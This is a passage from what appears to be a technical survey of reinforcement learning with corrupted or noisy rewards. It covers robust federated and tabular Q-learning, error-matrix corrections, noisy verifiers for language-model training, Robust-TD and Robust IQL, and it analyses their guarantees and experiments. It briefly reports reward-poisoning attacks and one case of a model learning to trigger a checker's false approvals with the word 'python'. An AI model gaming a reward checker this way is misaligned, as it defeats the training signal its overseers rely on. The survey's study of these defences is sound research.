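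When H rose from 500 to 64,000, the final error fell by a factor of about ten, close to the 11.3 that the theory predicts. But the grid has 5,000 state-action pairs, so in 500 steps a learner can visit at most a tenth of them and would report 0 for the rest. The small errors are hard to reconcile with this, so H may have meant samples per pair in these runs.

A separate experiment tested learning from real trajectories, for which the theorem again uses only every τ-th step, with τ depending on the slowest learner's mixing time and on log(NT). The problem had two actions and six states arranged in a ring, and four of the 1,600 learners were corrupted. The theory prescribed τ = 140, and each learner took 8,400 steps.

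| Steps kept | Readings kept per learner | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,400 | 0.0215 |
| Every 4th | 2,100 | 0.0565 |
| Every 7th | 1,200 | 0.268 |
| Every 10th | 840 | 1.396 |
| Every 140th | 60 | 4.982 |

Keeping every step was more than 200 times as accurate as following the theory, and about as accurate as using 8,400 independent samples, which gave an error of 0.0231. With τ at 140, a learner kept only two readings per epoch for twelve pairs, so most of its reports were zeros. When Maity and Mitra compared equal numbers of kept readings, 2,880 per learner, the error was 0.0441 with consecutive steps and 0.0362 with independent samples. Correlation therefore raised the error somewhat, but discarding steps raised it far more. The proof requires discarding steps, but in practice keeping them all works better on this problem.

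The last set of experiments used four standard tasks: Taxi, FrozenLake and CliffWalking from the single-learner tests, and the card game Blackjack. Corrupted learners sent −10⁶ or 10⁶, whichever did more damage. The table gives the largest error in the final Q-table, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | 1,600 learners, 0.25% corrupted | 4,800 learners, 0.25% corrupted | 3,200 learners, none corrupted | 3,200 learners, 1% corrupted |
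|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| CliffWalking | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Taxi | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blackjack | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In FrozenLake and CliffWalking, tripling the number of learners roughly halved the error, a slightly larger reduction than the predicted factor of √3. Blackjack improved little beyond 2,400 learners. The Taxi results are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, the error for 1,600 learners with no corruption is 0.51, which is worse than the 0.30 reported here with corruption.

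These tests provide little evidence about the algorithm's central idea. Each learner received one sample per state-action pair in each epoch, so honest learners had nothing to average and only the server combined samples. Maity and Mitra also did not measure how well the learned policies performed. In FrozenLake no action is worth more than 1, so an error of 0.10 could easily change which action looks best.

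### Networks without a server

Both federated algorithms depend on a trusted server. In the earlier *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021), learners instead exchange Q-values directly with their neighbours in a network, and each learner ignores the most extreme values it receives. If the network is well enough connected and each honest learner has at most F corrupted neighbours, the honest learners' values eventually come close to the optimum but generally don't reach it exactly.

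The problem Xie and colleagues study is harder in one respect, because each learner has its own private costs and the group tries to minimise the average. Nobody can find out a corrupted learner's true costs, so the goal is the best policy for the honest learners only. Each honest learner can find this policy if the actions' values are far enough apart. The guarantee covers only the long-run limit, so it does not show how much data the learners need or how much they gain by cooperating.

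Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, guarantee that the learners converge to the exact optimum, but they assume a weaker adversary. All learners are honest, and in each round an attacker can alter or block the messages on up to F links. The learners pass on their neighbours' values as well as their own, so copies of the same value arrive by several routes. A learner uses a value only if at least 3F+1 copies agree. This requires a densely connected network and more messages, and the guarantee again holds only in the limit. The method also doesn't protect against a hijacked learner, which can send the same false value along every route.

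## Undoing reward errors with an estimated error matrix

The trimmed mean works whatever the false rewards look like, but its guarantees hold only when a small share of rewards are false. A learner can tolerate far more errors if they follow a fixed random pattern, because it can then reverse the errors' average effect. Wang and colleagues developed this approach in a paper first posted in 2018 and published in 2020. They assume random relabelling and correct for it with a table of the error probabilities, called the confusion matrix or error matrix.

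### A reward that is right on average

Suppose there are two possible rewards, a high one h and a low one l. The sensor reports h as l with probability u, and l as h with probability v. The learner replaces every reported h with a number h′ and every reported l with a number l′, chosen so that the average is right in both cases:

(1−u) · h′ + u · l′ = h

v · h′ + (1−v) · l′ = l

With J = 1−u−v, the solution is

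h′ = ( (1−v)·h − u·l ) / J

l′ = ( (1−u)·l − v·h ) / J

If the true rewards are +1 and −1 and the sensor flips each with probability 0.2, then J is 0.6 and the corrected values are +1.67 and −1.67. An action that always earns +1 then averages 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1 after correction, whereas its reported rewards average only 0.6. The correction also raises the variance of this action's rewards from 0.64 to 1.78, because it scales up the noise along with the signal.

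With more than two reward values, there is one equation for each value. If C is the error matrix and R is the list of true values, the corrected values are C⁻¹R, provided C has an inverse.

### When the correction matters

With two reward values and the same error rates everywhere, the errors only shrink and shift the mean rewards. The parcel sensor from the introduction has error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, so an action's mean reported reward is 0.1 + 0.7 times its true mean. With γ = 0.9, ordinary Q-learning then converges to 0.7·Q* + 1, which ranks the actions in the same order as Q*. The correction recovers the right values, but it isn't needed to find the best policy.

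*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) uses this property to avoid estimating a matrix. It subtracts from each reward another reported reward drawn at random from all state-action pairs. The resulting mean is again the true mean, shrunk and shifted, so Q-learning still finds the best policy. Q-learning would also find it from the raw rewards, so the benefit of the subtraction is a smaller shift, but it adds variance.

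With three reward values, errors can change the ranking of actions. Suppose that rewards are 0, 1 or 10 and the sensor reports half of all tens as 0. An action that earns 10 on 15 per cent of tries and 0 on the rest has a true mean of 1.5 but a reported mean of 0.75, so it looks worse than an action that always earns 1. The correction counts each reported 10 as 20, which restores the correct order.

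A shift can also matter in tasks where episodes can end. If it makes the average reward per step negative, the learner does best by ending the episode quickly.

### Reward Robust Q-learning

The learner rarely knows the error matrix, so Wang and colleagues' algorithm estimates it during training. It begins with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming no errors, and repeats these steps:

1. It takes an action, observes the next state and the reported reward, and adds the reward to a list for that state-action pair. The lists have a maximum size, so old rewards eventually drop out.
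2. Once it has enough rewards in total, it takes a majority vote within each list. The most common value becomes the pair's presumed true reward.
3. It re-estimates the matrix. The estimated probability of reporting value i as value j is the share of j among all rewards from pairs whose vote was i.
4. It computes the corrected reward. A setting η between 0 and 1 can mix this with the reported reward, trading some bias for a lower variance.
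5. It makes the usual Q-learning update with the result.

The table shows steps 2 and 3 for four pairs with 100 rewards each.

| Pair | Reported +1 | Reported −1 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 18 | +1 |
| 2 | 78 | 22 | +1 |
| 3 | 21 | 79 | −1 |
| 4 | 19 | 81 | −1 |

Pairs 1 and 2 produced 40 reports of −1 among 200 rewards, and pairs 3 and 4 produced 40 reports of +1. Both estimated error rates are therefore 0.2.

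The majority vote needs several visits to each state-action pair. With five rewards per pair and a true flip rate of 0.2, about 6 per cent of votes are wrong. With one reward per pair, the vote always matches that reward, so the estimated flip rate is zero.

The vote also requires each pair's true reward to be constant. An action that delivers parcels safely 80 per cent of the time under a perfect sensor produces the same pattern of reports as one that always succeeds under a sensor that misses one delivery in five.

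But if the true reward is constant and the vote is right, the learner could use the winning value as the reward, with no added variance. Like the median of noise-free rewards discussed earlier, this works even when the false values are arbitrary. The matrix is more useful for rarely visited pairs, because the learner can estimate it on common pairs and apply it to a new pair from the first visit.

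### Convergence and the cost in samples

Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to Q* with probability 1 if the matrix is known and invertible. The corrected rewards are bounded and have the right mean, so the classical argument applies. The theorem does not cover the case where the matrix is estimated by vote.

They also bounded the number of samples needed by phased Q-learning, which draws a fresh batch of data for every state-action pair in each phase. According to their theorem, reward errors increase this number by a factor of at most order 1/det(C)². The determinant, det(C), is zero when the matrix has no inverse, and it equals J when there are two possible reward values.

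| Both error rates | Determinant | 1/determinant² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no limit |

At 0.5 the sensor's reports are coin tosses, and no amount of data helps.

The proof supports a somewhat different formula. It requires enough samples both to learn the transitions, of order 1/(1−γ)⁴, and to average out the reward errors, of order M²/((1−γ)²·det(C)²) for M reward values. The published bound omits the first requirement, so it is too low for long horizons. Ignoring constants, with two reward values and γ = 0.9, the second requirement is larger only if the determinant is below 0.2. Errors therefore require no extra samples until both error rates exceed 0.4.

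With many reward values, the determinant exaggerates the difficulty. If there are 17 values and 30 per cent of reports are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other values, the determinant is about 0.002. This suggests that the correction multiplies the variance by 216,000. But the correction stretches differences between rewards by a factor of only 1.47, which roughly doubles the variance.

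### Results on control tasks and Atari games

In CartPole, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 per step, for at most 200 steps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a noisy sensor sometimes reported −1 instead. The table gives Q-learning's average scores.

| Error rate | Reported rewards | Corrected, true matrix | Corrected, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
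| 0.3 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| 0.7 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |

The correction made little difference at an error rate of 10 per cent but a large one at 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, the average reported reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so a learner without the correction maximises its reported reward by dropping the pole.

The last entry in the table is puzzling because, when 70 per cent of reports are −1, a majority vote picks −1 for every pair, and the correction then shifts the rewards in the wrong direction. The runs with an estimated matrix must have used other information, such as the fact that the true reward is always +1.

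Pendulum has continuous rewards, so Wang and colleagues divided the reward range into 17 intervals. They tested NAF, a neural-network version of Q-learning for continuous actions, at a noise level of 0.3. It scored −4.52 with the reported rewards, −1.15 with rewards corrected using the true error matrix, and −1.36 with rewards corrected using an estimated matrix. Scores closer to zero are better.

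The Atari tests used PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly. Screen images almost never repeat exactly, so Wang and colleagues treated each batch of 32 adjacent images as one state when they estimated the matrix. Total scores over five games rose by 85 per cent at a noise level of 0.1 and by 81 per cent at 0.3. Carnival alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the gain at 0.3, and the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. Differences in single games are weak evidence because each result comes from three training runs.

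### The distributional reward critic

Reward Robust Q-learning cannot apply what it learns about one state to similar states. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025; first posted in January 2024) replaces the lists and votes with a neural network called a reward critic. The critic takes a state, an action and the next state, and predicts how likely the reported reward is to fall into each of several equal intervals.

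Their error model also covers continuous rewards. An error moves a reward to the same position in another interval. If the intervals are 2 wide, a true reward of 7.3, in the interval from 6 to 8, might appear as 1.3, in the interval from 0 to 2. The learner moves the reported reward to the interval that the critic rates most likely. If that is the interval from 6 to 8, the result is 1.3 + 6 = 7.3, the true reward.

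During training, a mistake counts for up to twice as much if the reported interval is far from the predicted one. This stops the network from ignoring rare high rewards, which matter most for finding a better policy.

The basic version must be given the range of rewards and the number of intervals. A general version estimates the range from the last 20 rounds of training, leaving out the top and bottom 1 per cent. It also trains several critics with different numbers of intervals. Intervals that are too wide merge values that the errors keep apart, which makes the reports look more predictable than they are. The prediction error therefore grows as the number of intervals rises, then levels off once that number is right. The learner uses the critic with that number of intervals.

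In tests on four simulated robot tasks, the basic version had the best score or came within 5 per cent of it in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. The next table shows the average scores on Pendulum over 50 runs, this time measured per episode.

| Share of errors | No correction | Matrix, estimated | Matrix, true | Critic, basic | Critic, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
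| 0.3 | −157 | −154 | −147 | −147 | −150 |
| 0.5 | −166 | −168 | −188 | −154 | −148 |
| 0.7 | −323 | −348 | −291 | −149 | −178 |
| 0.9 | −786 | −943 | −1,192 | −438 | −600 |

Even with the true matrix, the older correction sometimes did worse than no correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that it wastes information because it uses only the reported reward, not the state or action. It also depends on a scaling factor, which they didn't tune for the robot tasks. The critic adds little computing time. On the robot tasks, the general version took 34 minutes per run, compared with 26 for plain PPO.

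The critic has no convergence guarantee, and the tests favoured it because they moved wrong rewards to other intervals at random. The true interval therefore remained the most likely one even when 90 per cent of rewards were wrong. If 60 per cent of reports instead fell into the same wrong interval, the critic would choose that interval, while a correction with the known matrix would still be right on average. The critic can also fail when the true rewards are random. In the earlier shop example, where one visitor in five spends 10, it would treat the reward from every purchase as an error and move it to the interval containing 0.

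### Successors in language-model training

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns language models and software agents, which are often trained with an automatic checker that marks each attempt right or wrong. These methods adjust a policy directly, without a Q-table, but the two-value correction is the same. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds it to a method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. The comparison removes the constant shift, so the errors mainly shrink the learning signal by the factor J, and the correction restores its size.

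In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predicted that uncorrected training would improve performance when J is positive, stall when J is zero and worsen performance when J is negative. Their Python programming experiments showed this pattern. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the average validation score was 0.890 without errors, 0.870 with 30 per cent of rewards flipped, 0.806 with 40 per cent and 0.355 with 50 per cent. Moderate random errors may therefore need no correction.

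The newer methods can also estimate error rates from labelled examples, which avoids the need for constant true rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to operate desktop software, with a vision-language model judging success from the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their own tasks, with known outcomes, to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system. Corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over raw ones. Within one operating system, the correction only rescales and shifts the final reward, so it should barely affect which policy is best. The gain probably comes from the correction's effect on the training process.

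*CleanRM* (2026) lets the error rates vary between examples and estimates them using a few clean labels. Its correction is unbiased if those estimates are right.

### Errors that depend on the state

All these corrections fail if the learner applies the wrong error rates to a state-action pair. Suppose an adversary may flip 20 per cent of all rewards and uses all its flips on one of four equally visited pairs, flipping 80 per cent of that pair's rewards. A learner that corrects every pair using the true average error rates still gets the wrong answer.

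| Pair | True reward | Mean reported reward | Corrected, true average rates | Corrected, matrix estimated by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacked) | +1 | −0.6 | −0.33 | −0.71 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +2.33 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.14 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.14 |

The vote gives −1 for the attacked pair, so the learner counts the remaining accurate reports as errors and estimates that the sensor is almost perfect. With the average rates, it also greatly overvalues pair 2, which nobody attacked.

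Wang and colleagues suggest a separate matrix for each state. This works if the matrices are known, but a majority vote fails in any state where more than half the reports are false. Their method's limited memory lets it handle gradual change. In a five-state test, the estimates adapted after the error rates changed three times. An adversary that watches the learner could change how it corrupts rewards just after each new estimate.

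Errors can also concentrate in certain states without an adversary, because the learner seeks out whatever earns reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while false approvals that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, after training with a checker that wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", only 0.6 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 85.6 per cent after training with accurate rewards. Error rates can change as the learner improves. The share of wrong answers that one checker rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing them became stronger. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, so a calibration made before training may soon be out of date.

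### When the true rewards cannot be recovered

Even a fixed error matrix may be impossible to learn from the reports. With two reward values, error rates of 0.3 produce the same reports as error rates of 0.7 with every true reward flipped. So the learner has to assume that the sensor is right more often than wrong. Even under this assumption, it can't recover the exact means of random true rewards, but it can rank the actions.

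With three reward values, the ranking of the actions can also be lost. Suppose action X is reported as earning 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while action Y is always reported as earning 1. If the sensor is perfect, X has a mean of 2 and is better. But the sensor might misreport a true 0 as 10 one time in five. Then X always earns 0, and Y is better. The data are the same in both cases, even though both error matrices are invertible.

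*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result, the "no free lunch" theorem mentioned in the introduction. For every world with rewards between 0 and 1, the proof constructs a mirror world in which a true reward r becomes 1−r and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same thing. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does well in one world does badly in the other. If the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

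Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. From its observations alone, the robot cannot rule out that the reward for standing in the shower is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. Labelled examples can settle the question only if they include the shower, because calibrating the sensor only in the kitchen would reveal no errors.

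## Linear and neural Q-functions

The single-learner defences described so far mostly compare a reward with other rewards for the same state-action pair. This stops working when there are too many states to revisit. Suppose 11 measurements describe a robot's posture and each is divided into ten intervals, giving 10¹¹ possible states. After a million steps, many of the states the robot has visited will have only one recorded reward, and no estimator can determine from a single reward whether it is false.

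In such problems the learner replaces the table with a function that has far fewer adjustable numbers, called parameters. The learner can then apply what it learns in one state to similar states, but errors spread the same way, so one false reward can change the values of states the learner has never visited. A robust method has to pool rewards across states, as the distributional reward critic does, or limit how much any one reward can change the parameters.

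### Estimating values with a linear function

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies a simpler task than Q-learning, in which the learner follows a fixed policy and estimates the long-run value of each state under that policy. A list of K features, φ(s), describes each state s. The estimated value is a weighted sum of these features, ⟨φ(s), θ⟩, so the learner only has to find the K weights in θ.

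The standard method is temporal-difference learning, or TD. After moving from s to s′ and observing reward r, it makes the update

θ ← θ + α · [ r + γ·⟨φ(s′), θ⟩ − ⟨φ(s), θ⟩ ] · φ(s)

With accurate rewards and suitable step sizes, the weights converge to a limit θ*. Suppose instead that, with probability ε, an adversary replaces each reward with a false value that is fixed for each state. Maity and Mitra proved that the weights then converge to (1−ε)·θ* + ε·θ′, where θ′ is what TD would learn from the false rewards alone. By choosing those rewards, the adversary can make the weights converge to any values.

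For example, with a single feature that equals 1 in every state, a mean reward of 2 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 20. If one reward in a hundred is −198, the mean observed reward is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 198 = 0, and TD learns a value of 0.

### Robust-TD

The reward affects the update only through the product r·φ(s), which is a list of K numbers. Over a long run, the honest products average to a fixed list, b̄. Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, estimates those K averages instead of a separate mean reward for every state. At each step it does the following:

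1. It multiplies the observed reward by each feature of the current state and adds the K products to K lists.
2. From each list it takes every τ-th entry and computes the median of means of these entries, using L groups. The K results form the estimate b̂.
3. If b̂ is longer than a threshold, measured as a vector, it replaces b̂ with zero.
4. After a burn-in period, it makes the TD update with b̂ in place of r·φ(s).

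As in Robust Async-RAQ, skipping entries makes the remaining ones nearly independent. If n entries remain, L is somewhat more than 12εn, so the roughly εn false entries can spoil only about one group in twelve. With N entries in the original list, the error of each median is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most of order

√ε + √( τ · log(N/δ) / N )

times the scale of the honest rewards. Maity and Mitra describe this as the first guarantee for estimating a mean from data that are both correlated and adversarially corrupted.

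The guarantee requires at least four entries per group, which is possible only if ε is below 1/48, or about 2 per cent. With ten features, a mixing time of 10 steps and ε = 0.01, it also requires about 46 million steps, by which time the ten lists take up about 3.7 gigabytes. Memory use no longer depends on the number of states, but it still grows with the length of the run.

### What Robust-TD guarantees

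After T steps, the expected squared error of the weights is at most

Õ( τ_mix · σ² · G / T ) + O( ε · σ₁² · G ), with G = K / (ω²(1−γ)²)

Here τ_mix is a mixing time, σ₁ is the largest of 1 and the known limits on the mean and standard deviation of honest rewards, and σ also accounts for the size of the starting weights and of θ*. The Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. ω is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ. It measures how well the visited states distinguish the features, and it is close to zero if two features almost always vary together.

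The second term, which the paper describes as a small O(ε) error, is a squared error, so the error itself is of order √ε, the same as for Q-learning with a table. The paper also proves that, as in Q-learning, an error of order ρ√ε/(1−γ) is unavoidable, where ρ is the limit on the standard deviation. So the dependence on ε, ρ and γ is the best possible.

Maity and Mitra have no lower bound that contains 1/ω², but they suggest that rarely visited states are harder to protect. This is true for Robust-TD. Suppose each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. A state's list then contains a zero for every step the learner spends in another state. With ε = 0.01, each group has at most eight entries. If the learner visits the state on fewer than about 8 per cent of steps, most groups contain only zeros, so their median is zero. Robust-TD then learns as if the state gave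 no reward, however much uncorrupted data it collects.

Keeping a separate history for each state avoids this problem because it leaves out the zeros. Robust-TD is therefore better suited to features that are active on a large share of steps.

### The missing step to Q-learning

Maity and Mitra leave Q-learning with function approximation to future work. The reward is easier to handle, since a Q-learner could also estimate the average of r·φ(s,a) with a median of means. The harder part is the future value, which in Q-learning is the maximum of ⟨φ(s′,a′), θ⟩ over the next actions.

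For a fixed policy, this term does not include a maximum over actions and is linear in θ. If the data come from that same policy, TD updates move the weights towards θ* on average. Maity and Mitra's proof builds on this progress by accounting for the effects of noise and corruption. Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy while a different policy collects the data, so the weights may move away from the right answer even when every reward is accurate.

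Errors in a linear Q-function can grow even when every reward is correct. In a two-state example, the first state leads to the second, and the only feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight θ is 0. An update in the first state changes θ to θ + α·(γ·2θ − θ), which multiplies it by 1.08 when γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. A hundred such updates, with none in the second state, multiply any initial error by about 2,200. Better reward estimates can't prevent this growth.

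Tabular Q-learning avoids divergence because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged, and the Bellman operator shrinks the largest error. A robust linear Q-learner would need a further condition on the features or the behaviour policy even to converge on clean data.

### Clipping when honest rewards are extreme

If the only problem is heavy-tailed honest rewards, a linear learner does not need lists. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, skip any TD update whose size exceeds a limit that grows with time. Their method works even when the rewards have infinite variance, as can happen with the running times of some search algorithms. They assume that E|r|^(1+p) is finite for some p between 0 and 1, that the features can represent the true values exactly, and that the learner keeps its weights within a fixed distance of zero.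 If no feature is redundant, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as 1/T^p, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as much data when p = 1 and about 300 times as much when p = 0.4. In a simulation with 64 states, ordinary TD failed to converge and their method succeeded. But there was no adversary, and the growing limit would allow ever larger false rewards, as in Heavy-Q-Learning.

### Why implicit Q-learning tolerates bad data

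Neural networks can represent far more complicated value functions, but the guarantees are much weaker, and most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared methods that learn only from a fixed dataset. They found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) was unusually robust to corrupted data.

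IQL trains three networks:

- The Q-network moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ·V(s′), using the squared error.
- The value network moves V(s) towards the better Q-values among the actions recorded in the data. It does this by giving more weight to errors where V is too low.
- The policy network imitates the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of exp( β · (Q(s,a) − V(s)) ), where β is a setting.

For example, suppose the data contain two actions equally often in some state, with Q-values of 18 and 20. If errors where V is too low count nine times as much as errors where V is too high, V settles at 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 18 = 19.8. IQL thus gets close to the maximum without evaluating any action that is missing from the data.

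Yang and colleagues' ablations suggest that imitation contributes more to IQL's robustness than its method of training the value network does. A false Q-value can change the weight given to a recorded action, but the policy still learns from recorded behaviour. Pure imitation, which ignores rewards, lost only 0.4 per cent of its performance under random corruption, but it performed poorly even on clean data because it copied good and bad actions alike.

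They also proved a bound on how much corruption can change the value of IQL's policy. Apart from imitation errors, the loss is at most

2R/(1−γ)² · √( M·ζ/N )

where R limits the size of true rewards, ζ is the total corruption, N is the size of the dataset, and M measures how poorly the data cover the relevant actions. The loss vanishes if ζ grows more slowly than N, but a fixed share of false rewards makes ζ grow in proportion to N. With R = 1, M = 1 and γ = 0.9, shifting 30 per cent of rewards by 1 gives a bound of about 155, although no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. The theorem also assumes that the learner has already found the right value function, which Yang and colleagues justify separately.

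### The three parts of Robust IQL

IQL still did badly when the recorded next states were false. Yang and colleagues therefore made three changes, and called the result Robust IQL.

The first change is **state normalisation**, which subtracts the mean from each measurement in the recorded states and next states and divides by the standard deviation. This prevents measurements with large values from dominating the network. Earlier work had found little benefit on clean data, but Yang and colleagues found a clear benefit on corrupted data.

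The second is the **Huber loss**, which replaces the squared error when training the Q-network. With squared error, a target that is off by 1,000 pulls on the estimate a thousand times as hard as one that is off by 1. The Huber loss for an error x is

- x²/(2δ) if x is at most δ in size
- |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Beyond δ, the pull stays constant. The choice of δ affects the estimate. In the earlier shop example, where one visitor in five spends 10, the true mean is 2. The table shows the estimate that minimises each loss, given unlimited data.

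| Loss | Honest rewards only | One reward in 100 is −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | −9,998 |
| Huber, δ = 10 | 2 | 1.90 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A small δ treats real purchases as outliers, and a large one gives false rewards more influence. Yang and colleagues proved that Huber regression recovers the right Q-values under heavy-tailed noise, but they assume that the noise averages to zero, which an adversary's corruptions need not do.

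The third change is to use a **low quantile over several Q-networks**. IQL normally trains two and uses the smaller estimate. Networks tend to disagree more about corrupted data, so taking a low estimate reduces the weight of suspicious examples. But when next states are false, the targets contain extreme values, and the smaller estimate feeds into the next target. The underestimates build up until the Q-values become hugely negative.

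Robust IQL trains more Q-networks than IQL and takes a low quantile of their estimates instead of the minimum. Suppose five networks give 19.8, 19.9, 20, 20.1 and 20.2 for one example, and 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 for another. The average is 20 in both cases, but the 25 per cent quantile is 19.9 in the first and 15 in the second. The second example therefore gets less weight when the policy is trained. Using the minimum, 10, would penalise it much more. The low quantile works best against false values that are too high. If an adversary makes a good action look bad, a low quantile can make it look even worse.

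### Results for each kind of corruption

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on three simulated robots: a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. They corrupted 30 per cent of the records, one element at a time. They added noise in the random tests. For the adversarial tests, they used previously trained value functions to find harmful changes to states, actions and next states, and they reversed the sign of the rewards. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The table averages the published scores over the three robots.

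| Corrupted element | IQL, random | Robust IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | Robust IQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| States | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Next states | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Robust IQL helped most with false next states. It helped much less with false rewards, partly because IQL already handled them fairly well. Other methods did too. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, averaged 57.6 with random reward noise. SQL averaged 59.6 with reversed rewards, slightly more than IQL.

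The reward attack was also mild. If the 30 per cent of rewards that were reversed were chosen at random, every mean reward shrinks to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times its true value. This leaves the best policy unchanged, as with the uniform relabelling errors described earlier. A harder test would concentrate the false rewards on a few states or make them very large.

The attacker also did not adapt to the defence. Reversing the signs of rewards requires no knowledge of the Huber loss or the quantile. An attacker who knew both could look for false rewards on which all the networks agree, since the quantile penalises only disagreement.

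When Yang and colleagues varied the share of corrupted records on the walker from 0 to 50 per cent, Robust IQL performed best overall, particularly against false rewards and next states. In another test they corrupted all four elements at once, each at a rate of 20 per cent, and removed one part of the method at a time. Every part helped, and the Huber loss helped most. Because all four were corrupted together, this test doesn't show how much each part helps against false rewards alone. Each score in the main tests is an average of only four training runs, and the spread was sometimes wide. For the hopper with random reward noise, IQL scored 69.7 with a spread of 18.8, and Robust IQL 84.8 with a spread of 13.1.

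### Later work on Robust IQL

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) trains the networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also fit the data well. The theory is that a network that fits corrupted examples too closely will lack this property. On the half-cheetah with randomly corrupted states, applying the method to the value network raised Robust IQL's score from 26.0 to 33.7. The score was always above the original with training batches of 16 or more examples, but it fell to 24.5 with batches of 8 and to 9.7 with batches of 2. These results are for corrupted states, so they do not show whether the method also helps against corrupted rewards.

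*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) considers a learner that trains first on a fixed dataset and then in the environment, when both sources of data may be corrupted. It builds on Robust IQL and on policy expansion, a technique that keeps the old policy alongside a new one and chooses between their actions, for instance by comparing their Q-values. This can prevent a sudden loss of performance when online training begins. But if false rewards have distorted the Q-values, the learner may choose the worse action.

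### Attacks during online training

Online training gives an attacker more opportunities because the learner's choices determine what data it sees next. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2023) showed that falsifying the rewards in a small fraction of training steps can make several standard deep-learning methods learn bad policies. The attacker did not need to know the learning algorithm or how the environment worked. *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) extended this to attacks that steer the learner towards a particular policy with limited corruption.

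There is much less evidence for defences. Bouhaddi and Adi (2023), in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose training in several environments with different transition probabilities. The learner averages the Q-values from all of them, weighted by how often it uses each environment, and picks the action with the highest average. They assume that an attacker who wants to avoid detection cannot poison every reward everywhere.

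As in federated learning, a plain average gives little protection, because a large enough error in one environment can dominate it. A median would resist one corrupted environment if the others had similar values.

Bouhaddi and Adi also propose an alarm that goes off when the ratio of the variance of observed rewards across environments to the variance expected without an attack is too high. Suppose the expected rewards in five environments are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a variance of 2.5. Adding 10 to the first increases the variance to 12.5, but adding 10 to all five leaves it unchanged, so the alarm does not go off. The test also requires the expected clean reward for each environment, and a learner that had these could compare the observed rewards with them directly.

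Their attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm. The introduction mentions experimental results, but the paper reports none and leaves comparisons with other defences to future work. Bouhaddi and Adi returned to the problem in a 2024 paper, *When Rewards Deceive*, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues list among defences based on robust training and detection.

### A reward filter for wireless networks

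In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) tested a simple filter in a simulated wireless network. The learner uses soft actor-critic, which trains a policy network alongside two Q-networks, to adjust a transmitter and a panel that reflects radio signals towards the receivers. Its reward is based on the total data rate.

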